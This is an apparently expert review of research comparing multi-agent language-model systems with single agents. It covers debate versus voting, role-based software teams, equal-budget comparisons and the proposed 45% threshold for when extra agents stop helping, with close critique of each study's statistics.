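One alternative is to mix models, which may make different mistakes. Du and colleagues had ChatGPT and Google's Bard debate 20 problems. Together they solved 17, while ChatGPT alone solved 14 and Bard 11. Twenty problems are too few to establish much, and later results are less encouraging. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that debate between different models always lowered accuracy on a commonsense benchmark, even when strong models outnumbered weak ones. Choi and colleagues gave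 copies of one model different personas, with mixed results. Debate beat voting on medical questions, 84.2% to 82.4%, but voting beat the best debate on GSM8K, 93.7% to 89.0%.

In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), cooperative debate beat single agents on most datasets, but adversarial debate, where agents are told to oppose one another, sometimes did worse than single agents. Keeping agents independent looks more promising. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues improved results by up to 3.3% by having every agent draft an answer before any discussion, and by up to 7.4% by limiting contact between agents. Longer discussion before the vote slightly reduced accuracy.

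Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, filter the messages instead. Before each round, a language model picks out the answers that differ most from one another and from the majority. The agents see only those answers, the result of the last vote, and a measure of how certain each answer was. In one arithmetic problem, two agents answered 117 and a third gave the correct answer, 124. The team stayed with 117 in ordinary debate but switched to 124 with the filter.

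Across four small models, the method scored an average of 2.1 to 9.7 points higher than ordinary debate and 1.1 to 5.9 points higher than voting. However, the comparison with voting gives debate an advantage, because Nguyen and colleagues report the better of two rounds, and by the second round the four agents have produced 12 answers, while the vote used only four.

Voting first and debating only if the votes disagree takes less computation. Hu and colleagues tested this on MuSiQue's multi-step questions, giving three votes and a two-agent debate the same limit on generated tokens. When Llama's three votes all differed, debate corrected 16 wrong answers and made 2 right answers wrong. When at least two votes agreed, it corrected 31 and made 35 wrong. Hu and colleagues conclude that disagreement can be used to identify questions where debate is safe, but not which questions need it.

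Debate looks safer on three-way splits than it is, because the vote is seldom right on them and debate has few correct answers to overturn. Llama's vote was right on only about 12 of those 74 questions. With Ministral, debate overturned 9 of the roughly 18 correct votes on three-way splits, compared with 8 of about 73 when the votes were unanimous.

Holding a debate only when all three votes differed scored higher than the better of always voting and always debating, by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but gains this small could be due to chance. Choosing the better method for each question would have gained 12.3 and 9.0 points. The rule misses most of this gain because it skips debate whenever at least two votes agree, even if they agree on a wrong answer. That happened on 31 of the 47 questions that debate corrected for Llama.

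## Do agents with assigned job roles outperform one agent with the same tools?

A role-based team divides a job among agents with titles such as product manager, programmer and tester. In 2023, such teams wrote better software than a single model that produced a program in one step. But when researchers in 2026 gave a single agent the same tools and let it work in steps, it beat five of the six teams they tested. Much of the benefit of roles comes from good instructions and running the code, neither of which requires a second agent.

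### One request, five job titles

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) models its team of agents on a software company. In its worked example, a user wants a desktop drawing program. A product manager agent expands the request into a requirements document with goals, typical uses and rival products. From this document, an architect decides which files the program needs and how they will call one another. A project manager turns the files into a list of tasks. An engineer then writes the code, including a short file that opens a colour chooser and stores the user's choice. A quality-assurance engineer writes tests, one of which checks that the starting colour is black. Some of the documents in the example belong to a different program, a colour meter, so the example shows how the agents hand over work but is not a reliable record of a single run.

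MetaGPT's agents exchange documents instead of chatting, because details tend to get lost as a message passes through several agents. Each agent posts its document to a shared pool and reads only the kinds its role needs. The engineer agent also runs its code and can try up to three times to fix errors.

In *ChatDev*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave agents similar job titles but had them talk in pairs. During code review, for example, a reviewer gives instructions and a programmer revises the code until it stops changing or they reach ten rounds. The programmer can first ask for missing details, such as the exact name of a software library. Only the agreed solution, not the conversation, passes to the next phase.

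Three other frameworks often appear in later tests. CAMEL pairs an agent that acts as the user with one that acts as an assistant. AutoGen lets developers define agents that solve a task through conversation. AgentVerse changes which agents are on the team as the work proceeds.

### What the original results compared

With GPT-4, MetaGPT solved 85.9% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Hong and colleagues compared this with the 67% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 alone. But when they ran GPT-4 themselves, it averaged 72%, or 81% when a script extracted the code from its responses. Letting the engineer agent run its code also added 4.2 points to MetaGPT's score. Without that step, MetaGPT would score about 81.7%, almost the same as the 81% for GPT-4 alone.

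HumanEval is a poor test of roles because each problem requires only one function, which leaves an architect little to do. On two larger programming tasks, an engineer agent alone scored 1 out of 4 for whether its programs worked, while a team that also had a product manager, an architect and a project manager scored 4. However, removing the architect also removes the design step, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the extra agent or the extra step mattered.

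Qian and colleagues compared systems that write whole programs, with GPT-3.5 as the underlying model. Their quality score multiplies three measures: whether the code is complete, whether it runs and how closely it matches the request. The multi-agent system ChatDev scored 0.395, and the single-agent system GPT-Engineer scored 0.142. But GPT-Engineer wrote each program in one step, using about 7,200 tokens, while ChatDev used about 22,900.

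When Qian and colleagues deleted the role descriptions from ChatDev's prompts, its score fell to 0.221. They explain that the programmer agent builds a graphical interface if told to prefer one, and otherwise writes a command-line program. A developer could give a single agent the same instruction.

The two papers also contradict each other, with each group reporting that its own system did better. On whether the programs work, Hong and colleagues score MetaGPT's 3.75 out of 4 and ChatDev's 2.25. Qian and colleagues report that 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. Each group chose its own tasks and scoring.

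### Which parts of a role need a second agent?

A role can change an agent's instructions, its tools, the information it sees, and whether it checks its own work or another agent's. Different instructions or tools do not require a second agent. Software can prompt one agent to plan, then write the code, then test it. In MetaGPT, the product manager can search the web and the engineer can run code, but one agent could do both.

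Hiding information requires a separate context, and therefore a second agent. A tester given only the requirements and the finished code can't be misled by the programmer's reasoning.

In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026) test a single agent that plays every role in turn. The software keeps one conversation and supplies the next role's instructions at each step. They prove that this gives the same distribution of transcripts as a team of separate agents if every agent uses the same model and sees the whole history. The history must also determine whose turn comes next, tools must return the same result for the same input, and both arrangements must use the same random choices or none. Under these conditions, the model receives the same text at each step in both arrangements, so its next message has the same probabilities. The proof does not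 cover teams in which some agents see only part of the history.

A single conversation can also take less computation, because the model stores its intermediate calculations for text it has already processed. Suppose a brief has 1,000 tokens and three roles each add 500. If each role is a separate agent that reads the brief and any earlier additions, the three agents process inputs of 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens, or 4,500 in total. One agent processes the brief and the first two additions once each, or 2,000 tokens.

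Xu and colleagues found that the single agent matched teams using the same model, at lower cost, on seven benchmarks that included coding, mathematics and travel planning. They added each role's instructions at the end of the conversation, whereas the proof assumes they come at the start, so the proof does not cover these experiments. In a pilot test, the single agent also matched a team that combined two different models. The proof does not apply to mixed teams either, and a better-chosen mixture might still outperform the single agent.

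### Re-tests under common conditions

For *MASLab* (2025), Huang, Ye and colleagues rebuilt more than 20 published methods in one codebase and checked each step by step against the original. With Llama 3.3 70B, AgentVerse averaged 61.2% across ten benchmarks and AutoGen 53.8%. The model alone averaged 58.9%, or 61.1% when prompted to reason step by step, so AgentVerse gained almost nothing over a better prompt. With Qwen2.5-72B, AgentVerse and AutoGen both did worse than the plain model, and majority voting had the highest average of all the methods.

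As in the debate experiments, the method used to extract and grade answers can change the rankings. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, AgentVerse scored 79.0% when a language model extracted and judged its answers, but 25.6% when a fixed rule looked for answers in a particular format. Huang and colleagues found that language-model judgements agreed with human judgements more than 98% of the time, compared with 65% for the best fixed rule.

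Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared six teams with a single agent on ten benchmarks. All of them used GPT-4.1, with the same available tools and the same scoring. Each system attempted 3,302 tasks in each of three runs:

| System | Correct | Gap to single agent | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | – | 23,700 |
| EvoAgent (evolves its agents' prompts) | 79.7% | +3.1 points | 30,000 |
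| ChatEval (experts who debate) | 74.9% | −1.7 points | 103,000 |
| Multi-agent debate | 74.7% | −2.0 points | 33,000 |
| Jarvis (a planner and task executors) | 69.3% | −7.3 points | 8,700 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | −8.1 points | 7,700 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | −8.8 points | 11,600 |

EvoAgent beat the single agent in all three runs, but about 65 of its 101 extra correct answers per run came from BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. On the other nine benchmarks combined, it led by only 1.2 points. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen used less than half as many tokens as the single agent, which may partly explain why they scored lower.

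ChatEval gained 22 points on a test of following detailed instructions, but on AIME, a mathematics competition, it scored 4% against the single agent's 49%. A small budget can't explain the low score, since ChatEval used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent. Fu and colleagues also compared the first answer from ChatEval's maths expert with the team's final answer on 371 arithmetic problems. In 36 cases the expert's first answer was right and the team's final answer was wrong, while the reverse happened only 6 times.

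The same study includes GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, files and other tools. Jarvis answered 77 correctly, compared with 62 for the single agent, and used 28% fewer tokens. This is good evidence for a planner with task executors, though it comes from one run. With a different model, Qwen3-32B, the single agent beat all six teams, scoring 31% to Jarvis's 26%. On GAIA the single agent could delegate web research to a search helper, so it was not strictly working alone.

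The highest GAIA score, 66.7%, came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, which created agents and assigned their roles during the task. Like the other systems, it used GPT-4.1, but Fu and colleagues compared it only with systems in their own framework, which had different software and execution limits. Better software or looser limits could have raised Claude Code's score even if the extra agents had no effect. Measuring the agents' effect would require running a single agent in Claude Code under the same conditions.

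### Stronger models gain less from roles

*Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reran earlier experiments with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a stronger model than those in the original papers. The table gives the single agent's score, then the team's. MetaGPT's original score comes from its own paper because Gao and colleagues misquote it.

| Team and benchmark | Original models | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
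|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, HumanEval | 67.0% → 85.9% | 90.2% → 93.2% |
| Analyst, coder and tester, basic Python tasks | 52.2% → 68.2% | 79.6% → 80.8% |
| Debate, grade-school arithmetic | 77% → 85% | 93.8% → 94.6% |

Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a model that is already right 94% of the time can gain at most six points. But the teams also corrected a smaller share of the remaining errors. MetaGPT's share fell from 57% to 31%, the coding team's from 33% to 6%, and debate's from 35% to 13%.

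Extra roles can also make results worse. In the coding team, the analyst and tester sometimes raised so many unnecessary special cases that the coder's program failed. According to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), the software company Warp tried separate agents for planning, testing and reasoning but got more consistent results from one primary agent.

Gao and colleagues found an exception on AIME, where teams consistently beat the single agent but read 220 times as many tokens and wrote 11 times as many. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the single agent could run Python and take several steps, and it beat all six teams on AIME.

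### The best cases for role-based teams

Creative work may suit teams better, since it has no single correct answer that agents could abandon during discussion. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* reports that teams of language models were more creative than both single agents and human teams. The model teams' ideas were more novel than the human ones and about as useful.

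Teams have also done well at scientific data analysis. In *ST-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 scored 11.0 out of 100 when limited to one turn, while nine of ten trained team workflows scored higher, with the best at 32.0. The teams did better mainly because they produced usable numbers more often. The strongest teams and GPT-5 met a similar share of the targets when they produced usable numbers. A single agent with time to correct failed attempts might close much of this gap.

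The strongest evidence for assigned roles comes from medicine. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult published cases into exercises in which a doctor or a model must ask for each piece of information. Their Microsoft system has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one challenges the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending, and one checks the panel's work for consistency.

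OpenAI's o3 model alone diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly and ordered an average of $7,850 worth of tests and visits per case. With the panel, it diagnosed 81.9% correctly at an average of $4,735. In one case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Alone, o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795.

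The saving for o3 was statistically significant, but the 3.3-point gain in accuracy was not. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average gain across models was 11 points. The panel's instructions were much more detailed than those for o3 alone, which told it to order enough tests but did not mention cost. Nori and colleagues did not compare the panel with a single simulated doctor given equally detailed instructions. Since one model plays all five doctors, the results are better evidence that the detailed instructions help than that separate agents do.

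Running several panels independently and having another panel choose the final diagnosis raised accuracy to 85.5%, at a cost of $7,184. The gain over o3 alone was significant, but o3 alone had only one attempt at each case, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the roles from that of repeated sampling.

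## Does the advantage survive when the computing budget is equal?

On questions that a model can answer by reasoning alone, most of a team's advantage disappears when a single agent has the same reasoning budget as the whole team. Stanford researchers Tran and Kiela tested this in April 2026 with four models and five kinds of team. The single agent had the highest average score at every budget except the smallest. The clearest exceptions came from one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the evidence only partly supports Tran and Kiela's explanation for them.

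### What unequal budgets hide

A multi-agent system's higher score may only reflect the extra tokens it uses, and few early studies corrected for this. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, reran several published methods with a limit of 20 model calls or 10,000 tokens per question. A debate among six agents over three rounds makes 18 calls, so they compared it with a vote among up to 20 answers. The vote did better on every benchmark except one, where the two tied.

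Debate and voting are identical for the first six calls. Debate fell behind once the agents began reading one another's answers, and it did even worse when Wang and colleagues counted tokens, because each later round adds more text to read. On a number puzzle, however, GPT-4 did much better than voting on an equal budget when it proposed partial solutions and judged which to continue. GPT-3.5 did worse with the same method.

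### One budget, five teams

Tran and Kiela capped the thinking tokens for each question at six levels, from 100 to 10,000. The single agent could use the whole allowance, while the members of a team split it equally. The study tested five kinds of team. The relay has a planner, a chain of workers and an aggregator. In the subtask team, workers handle independent parts of the question at the same time. In the parallel-roles team, each worker approaches the whole question from an assigned angle. In the debate, two agents give answers and criticise each other's before a judge chooses. In the ensemble, a judge picks from answers produced independently.

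The questions came from FRAMES and from the hardest part of MuSiQue, where each question requires four linked facts. Such a question might ask for the population of the town where the founder of the company that built a certain ship was born. The models were Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. These are the average scores over the eight pairings of model and benchmark:

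| Thinking cap | Single agent | Relay | Subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
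| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela set aside the 100-token results because the models could hardly reason with so few tokens. The single agent's lead over the best team is largest at 1,000 tokens, where it is three points, and almost disappears by 10,000. The remaining lead depends on DeepSeek's results on MuSiQue, where the single agent led every team by about six points or more. Without those results, the parallel-roles team and the ensemble would be slightly ahead at the highest cap.

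But the teams used far more thinking tokens to reach similar scores. Under the 10,000-token cap, Qwen's single agent used 1,307 tokens on average and scored 26.3% on FRAMES. The ensemble used 5,571 tokens for the same score, and the parallel-roles team used 4,850 to reach 27.1%. The study gave each system the same token limit, but the single agent usually used less of it.

The uncertainty ranges in the paper look too narrow. For Qwen's single agent at 1,000 tokens, the range is 26.0% to 27.1%, but with 1,175 questions the uncertainty should be about 2.5 points either way. Comparing the systems question by question gives firmer evidence. On MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens, Gemini Flash's single agent was right and its relay wrong on 124 questions, and the reverse was true on 72. For Qwen the counts were 96 and 60, and chance alone would rarely produce gaps as large as both of these.

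### The data processing inequality

Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's lead with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context, and M the messages that a later agent receives. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures, in bits, how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y.

The agents write M using only C, so M adds nothing about Y for a reader who already has C. In symbols, I(Y; M | C) = 0. The information that C and M carry together can be added up in either order:

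I(Y; C) + I(Y; M | C) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M).

The second term on the left is zero, and the last term on the right cannot be negative. Therefore

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C).

Messages between agents cannot contain more information about the answer than the context they came from, so an ideal reader of the full context makes no more errors than an ideal reader of the messages.

In the earlier example, a company's revenue rose by 20% in the year it bought a rival. An investor asks whether revenue would have grown by more than 10% without the purchase, and before seeing the records, yes and no are equally likely. The full records determine the answer, so they carry one bit of information about it. Suppose one agent summarises them as "revenue up 20%, costs up in step" and leaves out the purchase. If the summary would read the same whether the answer was yes or no, it carries zero bits, and a later agent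 that sees only the summary can do no better than chance, however much computing it uses.

The theorem is sound, but it supports weaker conclusions about real models than this example suggests. A single agent's reasoning also comes from C, so by the same theorem it adds no information either. Yet raising the thinking cap from 100 to 2,000 tokens lifted Gemini Pro's single-agent score on FRAMES from 36.8% to 70.0%. Reasoning helps because it puts information into a form the model can use, and another agent's message can do the same.

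Some teams also avoid the loss in the example. Tran and Kiela's relay gives every worker the original question and the earlier results, so a worker lacks only the reasoning behind them. The right answer appeared in the relay's reasoning but was lost before the end on just 23 of the 124 questions that only Gemini Flash's single agent answered correctly. On some of the others, an earlier worker may have dropped a necessary clue. The relay also considered nearly twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent, which sometimes led it away from the question.

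The argument also depends on the single agent already having all the information the team would see. If a subagent searches the web, its report can contain facts missing from the lead agent's context. A different model can also contribute knowledge from its training. In either case, I(Y; M | C) can be greater than zero, and then the proof does not apply. A single agent could run the same searches, but it would have to fit the results into one context.

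### When a single agent uses its context badly

Since the theorem concerns an ideal reader, Tran and Kiela predicted that teams would become competitive when a single agent made poor use of its context. They tested this with Qwen on MuSiQue at a cap of 1,000 tokens, damaging the text in several ways:

| Damage | Single agent | Relay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 30% of tokens replaced at random | 24.3% | 21.7% |
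| 50% replaced | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| 70% replaced | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 70% masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 70% deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The relay overtook the single agent when random tokens or masks covered most of the text, but not when the text was merely shorter or contained distractions. This supports the prediction less than it seems to, because the procedure in the paper's appendix damages the model's own reasoning and leaves the question intact, whereas the main text describes damage to the context before the model starts. With 70% of its reasoning replaced, the single agent scored 20.0%, the same as when it had only 100 tokens to think. The experiment therefore provides evidence about agents with almost no usable reasoning, but little about agents that struggle with long documents.

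Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, provide better evidence on long documents. The lead agent in their system writes code that splits the input into pieces and can call a second model on each piece. The lead agent does not read the input directly. The OOLONG inputs are 131,000 tokens long and contain few lines that the model can safely ignore. GPT-5 scored 44% on them when it read everything at once and 56% with this method, but the average cost rose from 14 to 43 cents per task. On a variant that requires comparing pairs of entries, the score rose from 0.1 to 58.

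Much of that second gain did not depend on using multiple agents. When the lead agent could write code but could not call another model, it still scored 43.9 on the paired task, although its score on ordinary OOLONG fell to 36%. At Apple, Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026). GPT-5 did better without the extra model calls on two of three benchmarks, while Qwen3-Coder did better with them on all three. When the input fitted within the model's context limit, the recursive method often did worse than the plain model. Dividing up the reading seems most useful when a text is very long and most of it matters to the task.

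### The Gemini exceptions

Teams had their strongest results in Tran and Kiela's study with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On FRAMES with a 500-token cap, the relay and the debate each scored 66%, against 60% for the single agent. On MuSiQue, debate beat the ordinary single agent at all six caps, for instance by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. Prompting the single agent to compare several readings of the question first raised its score at that cap to 45.5%, which closed most of the gap.

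Tran and Kiela point out that Gemini's interface did not enforce the budgets. According to Google's documentation, the model may use more or fewer tokens than the budget, and the minimum budget for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 128. A budget of 100 tokens was therefore below the minimum even before a team divided it among its agents. On FRAMES with that budget, the interface reported 84 thinking tokens for the single agent and 281 for the relay, which may explain much of the relay's lead of 65.4% to 36.8%.

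This explanation fails at 500 tokens, because the interface reported 494 thinking tokens for the single agent and only 354 for the relay. Tran and Kiela suspect that these counts are unreliable, and note that the relay's visible thoughts were longer. But according to Google, the visible thoughts are summaries, so their length does not measure how much the model thought. The limit on thinking also does not cover the plans and results that the relay's planner and workers write out, and this extra writing may have helped the relay.

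Newer models make such experiments harder to control. Google now recommends broad thinking levels for Gemini 3 instead of token budgets. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, some Claude models still accept a thinking budget, but those that adjust their thinking automatically do not. For these models, users can choose an effort level, which is only guidance, and set a hard limit on each request's total output. Both companies report how many thinking tokens a model used, so researchers can still compare systems by measured token use. When Tran and Kiela removed the cap altogether, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.1% on MuSiQue as a single model and 48.9% as a relay.

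### Different ways to count the cost

A budget for thinking ignores the cost of reading other agents' messages. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, count both. If an agent has a window of W tokens, the question takes q, each of the other n − 1 agents sends a message of m tokens, and fixed overhead takes c, the room left for thinking is

g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c.

With a 2,000-token context window, a 200-token question, 300-token messages and no overhead, an agent that reads messages from four teammates has 600 tokens left for thinking, while an agent that reads none has 1,800. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings with equal windows and group sizes. The difference between them was greatest in small windows and nearly disappeared in large ones.

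In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) found results more favourable to teams when they measured computing use as estimated running time. With Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 exam-style questions, the best vote scored 68.7% and the best debate 70.0%. The best score, 71.4%, came from a mixture of agents, in which successive layers of agents combine the previous layer's answers. These are the best results from 34 configurations, so some of the difference may be luck.

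Teams keep their advantage on at least some tasks when the computing budget is equal. In clinical prediction, *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) reports that repeated sampling with about 19,000 tokens per patient note barely improved on a single agent that used 1,900, while structured teams made meaningful gains with 17,000 to 20,000 tokens.

### What a matched budget leaves out

Systems that use the same number of tokens can take different amounts of time. Agents working in parallel can finish sooner than a single agent with the same token budget, but agents working in sequence save no time, because each has to wait for the one before it.

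Two systems that use the same number of tokens can also differ in cost, because a token from a small model is usually cheaper than one from a large model. This matters for results like those in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, which reports that teams of small models consistently beat much larger single agents on tasks with heavy tool use.

Some users will pay for more tokens to get a better answer, as users of Anthropic's research system do. On FRAMES, a single Gemini Pro agent stopped improving at about 70%, while the ensemble reached 71.9% with nearly four times as much thinking. The gain of about two points may be due to chance, but if it is real, it could be worth the money when mistakes are expensive.

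Tran and Kiela's results apply least well to tasks with tools, which their experiments did not include. Most of the tokens that an agent with tools processes are input. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes coding tests in which models read more than 150 tokens for each one they wrote, so a cap on thinking tokens would have covered only a small fraction of the total. Agents can also use tools to find new facts and check their work.

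*WybeCoder* (2026) has agents write programs along with machine-checked proofs. Up to a budget of about 1,200 model calls, giving one team more calls worked better than starting a second team. For agents working sequentially, the equivalent limit was about 22 calls. This suggests that a team guided by a proof checker can use a large budget well, but it does not show which system solves more problems for the same money. Kim and colleagues address that question more directly by comparing single agents and teams with the same tools and a nominally equal budget.

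## Which tasks gain from a team, and which lose?

Teams gain most on tasks whose parts agents can research separately, and lose most on short tasks where each step depends on the one before. Kim and colleagues found both extremes in the most comprehensive comparison so far: teams raised success on financial analysis by as much as 81% and cut it on a crafting game by as much as 70%. They also propose a rule that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The rule did well on two software benchmarks, but its statistical support is weak and it failed a later test on customer service.

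### Six benchmarks and 260 configurations

The study first appeared as a preprint in December 2025, and Kim and colleagues published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration*. Early accounts, including Kim and colleagues' January 2026 post on Google's research blog, describe 180 configurations on four benchmarks. Later versions add two software benchmarks, bringing the total to 260 configurations.

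A configuration is one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. The five arrangements are a single agent and four types of team (independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid). The nine models are three sizes of GPT-5, three Gemini models from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. Anthropic withdrew Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, so the count for the two software benchmarks includes only eight. Every arrangement had the same task prompts, tools and rules for trimming a full context.

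These are the average scores, with the best and worst kind of team on each benchmark:

| Benchmark and task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent: analyse companies | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | about 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus: find facts across many web pages | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | about 21% (independent) |
| Workbench: office tasks such as email and scheduling | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | about 56% (independent) |
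| Terminal-Bench: jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralized) |
| SWE-bench Verified: fix reported faults in real software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| PlanCraft: craft items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

The approximate scores were calculated from published relative changes. The Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench averages also include Gemini 3 Flash. Each configuration attempted only 20 tasks on those two benchmarks, so differences of a point or two there mean little. The other benchmarks had 50 to 100 tasks.

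All four kinds of team did better than a single model on Finance Agent and worse on PlanCraft and SWE-bench. The relative change averaged only −0.3% across all benchmarks and kinds of team because a very large gain and a very large loss nearly cancelled out.

### Why financial analysis gained and crafting lost

Individual runs suggest a reason for the contrast. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, the single agent looks up the recipe, which needs six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three pattern. It then moves the blocks to the crafting grid and crafts the wall, finishing in three turns. A centralized team assigns the recipe lookup to one subagent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. But the lookup is instant and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the crafting needs delegating, and the rest of the team's effort goes into messages.

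On a financial question about a merger, the single agent searches news and then company filings, both without much depth, and spends turns three to seven following one lead after another. The centralized team assigns one subagent to regulatory material while the others look elsewhere. Because the searches run in parallel, the team covers more sources before the lead agent combines the findings.

The distinction between decomposable and sequential tasks fits both examples, but it is hard to apply in advance. Kim and colleagues rate each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1, partly by how strictly its steps depend on one another, and suggest that teams help below about 0.40. But Finance Agent, where teams gained the most, scores 0.407, almost the same as PlanCraft, where they lost the most, at 0.419. The rating also depends partly on how badly teams did on each benchmark, which a developer would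 not know for a new task.

### Equal budgets, unequal numbers of turns

The gain in finance may also come partly from extra steps. The researchers say they matched the maximum total number of iterations, giving the single agent more rounds to make up for having no teammates. But the single agent had only ten steps, while the centralized subagents had 45 in total and a decentralized team could take 27 (three agents, three rounds, three steps each).

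Teams also took more turns, averaging 27.7 for a centralized team and 44.3 for a hybrid one, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Kim and colleagues call this increase coordination overhead, and report it as 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralized, 285% for centralized and 515% for hybrid. They describe the overhead in some places as extra tokens and in others as extra messages, but the percentages match the turn counts. Token use rose as well, and single agents achieved 3.1 times as many successes per token as centralized teams and 5.0 times as many as hybrid ones.

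A single agent that could take 45 steps might therefore have found some of the financial information that the team found. On PlanCraft, however, the teams took more turns but still lost, so a shortage of total steps can't explain that result. The researchers think coordination messages crowded out reasoning.

### The 45% rule

To generalise beyond individual benchmarks, Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's success rate. Its 19 terms include the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single-agent score and several measures of coordination. Some terms multiply two quantities, so that the effect of one can depend on the other. The terms behind the 45% rule are

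0.040a − 0.236as,

where a is the number of agents on a logarithmic scale and s is the single-agent score, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. With everything else fixed, adding agents changes the prediction at a rate of 0.040 − 0.236s. This is positive when s is low, zero at s = 0.17 and negative above that. The researchers convert 0.17 into a single-agent score of about 45%.

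The exact threshold is doubtful because the 0.040 estimate is very uncertain, with a range from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if 0.236 were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average single-agent score to 0.7 above it. The calculation also holds overhead fixed, although adding agents raises it.

The negative interaction between single-agent score and team size is also uncertain. The 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to be similar. After a correction for this, the interaction was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). The single-agent score alone remained significant, and the researchers call this the most robust support for their rule. But its coefficient is positive, which means that all systems, including teams, tend to do better on tasks that one agent handles well. This result does not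 show that strong agents gain less from teammates.

The best evidence for the rule comes from SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. The rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 cases, covering eight models on each benchmark. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 nano rose from 5% to 35%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70% to 55% even with its best team. The one wrong prediction was that a team would not improve on GPT-5 alone, when the score rose from 65% to 70%.

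Choosing the best of four teams after seeing their scores raises the chance that a gain appears by luck. If a developer had chosen one kind of team beforehand, the rule would have been right in 11 to 15 of the 16 cases, depending on the kind.

Measurement error can also make the rule look better than it is. Suppose a single agent and a team both have a true success rate of 45%, and their scores on 20 tasks differ only by chance. If the single agent happens to score above 45%, it will probably also beat the team, and if it scores below 45%, it will probably do worse than the team. The rule would appear correct about three times in four, even though the team made no difference. This problem is smaller for models whose true rate is far from 45%.

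### A test on customer service

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on a kind of task missing from the original study. The agents handled airline, retail and telecom requests from a customer played by another language model. In the team, a lead agent talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third advised on company policy. The team's limit on generated tokens was based on the number the single agent had used. The experiment covered six models and all three kinds of request, and produced about 7,950 conversations.

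The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and subject that met the study's basic checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, its average loss was 28 percentage points. On the two combinations where the single agent was weak enough for the rule to predict a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent on these two combinations, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

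These results give serious reason to doubt the rule, but the team had a design flaw. Its lead agent made plans without seeing the technical descriptions of the tools, and about three-quarters of its orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment with it. The choice of simulated customer also affected the results. In the combination that ended in a tie, the single agent scored near 45%, but the team won by 10 points with the benchmark's usual customer model. The study also could not determine whether losses grow as the single agent gets stronger, which is the rule's central claim.

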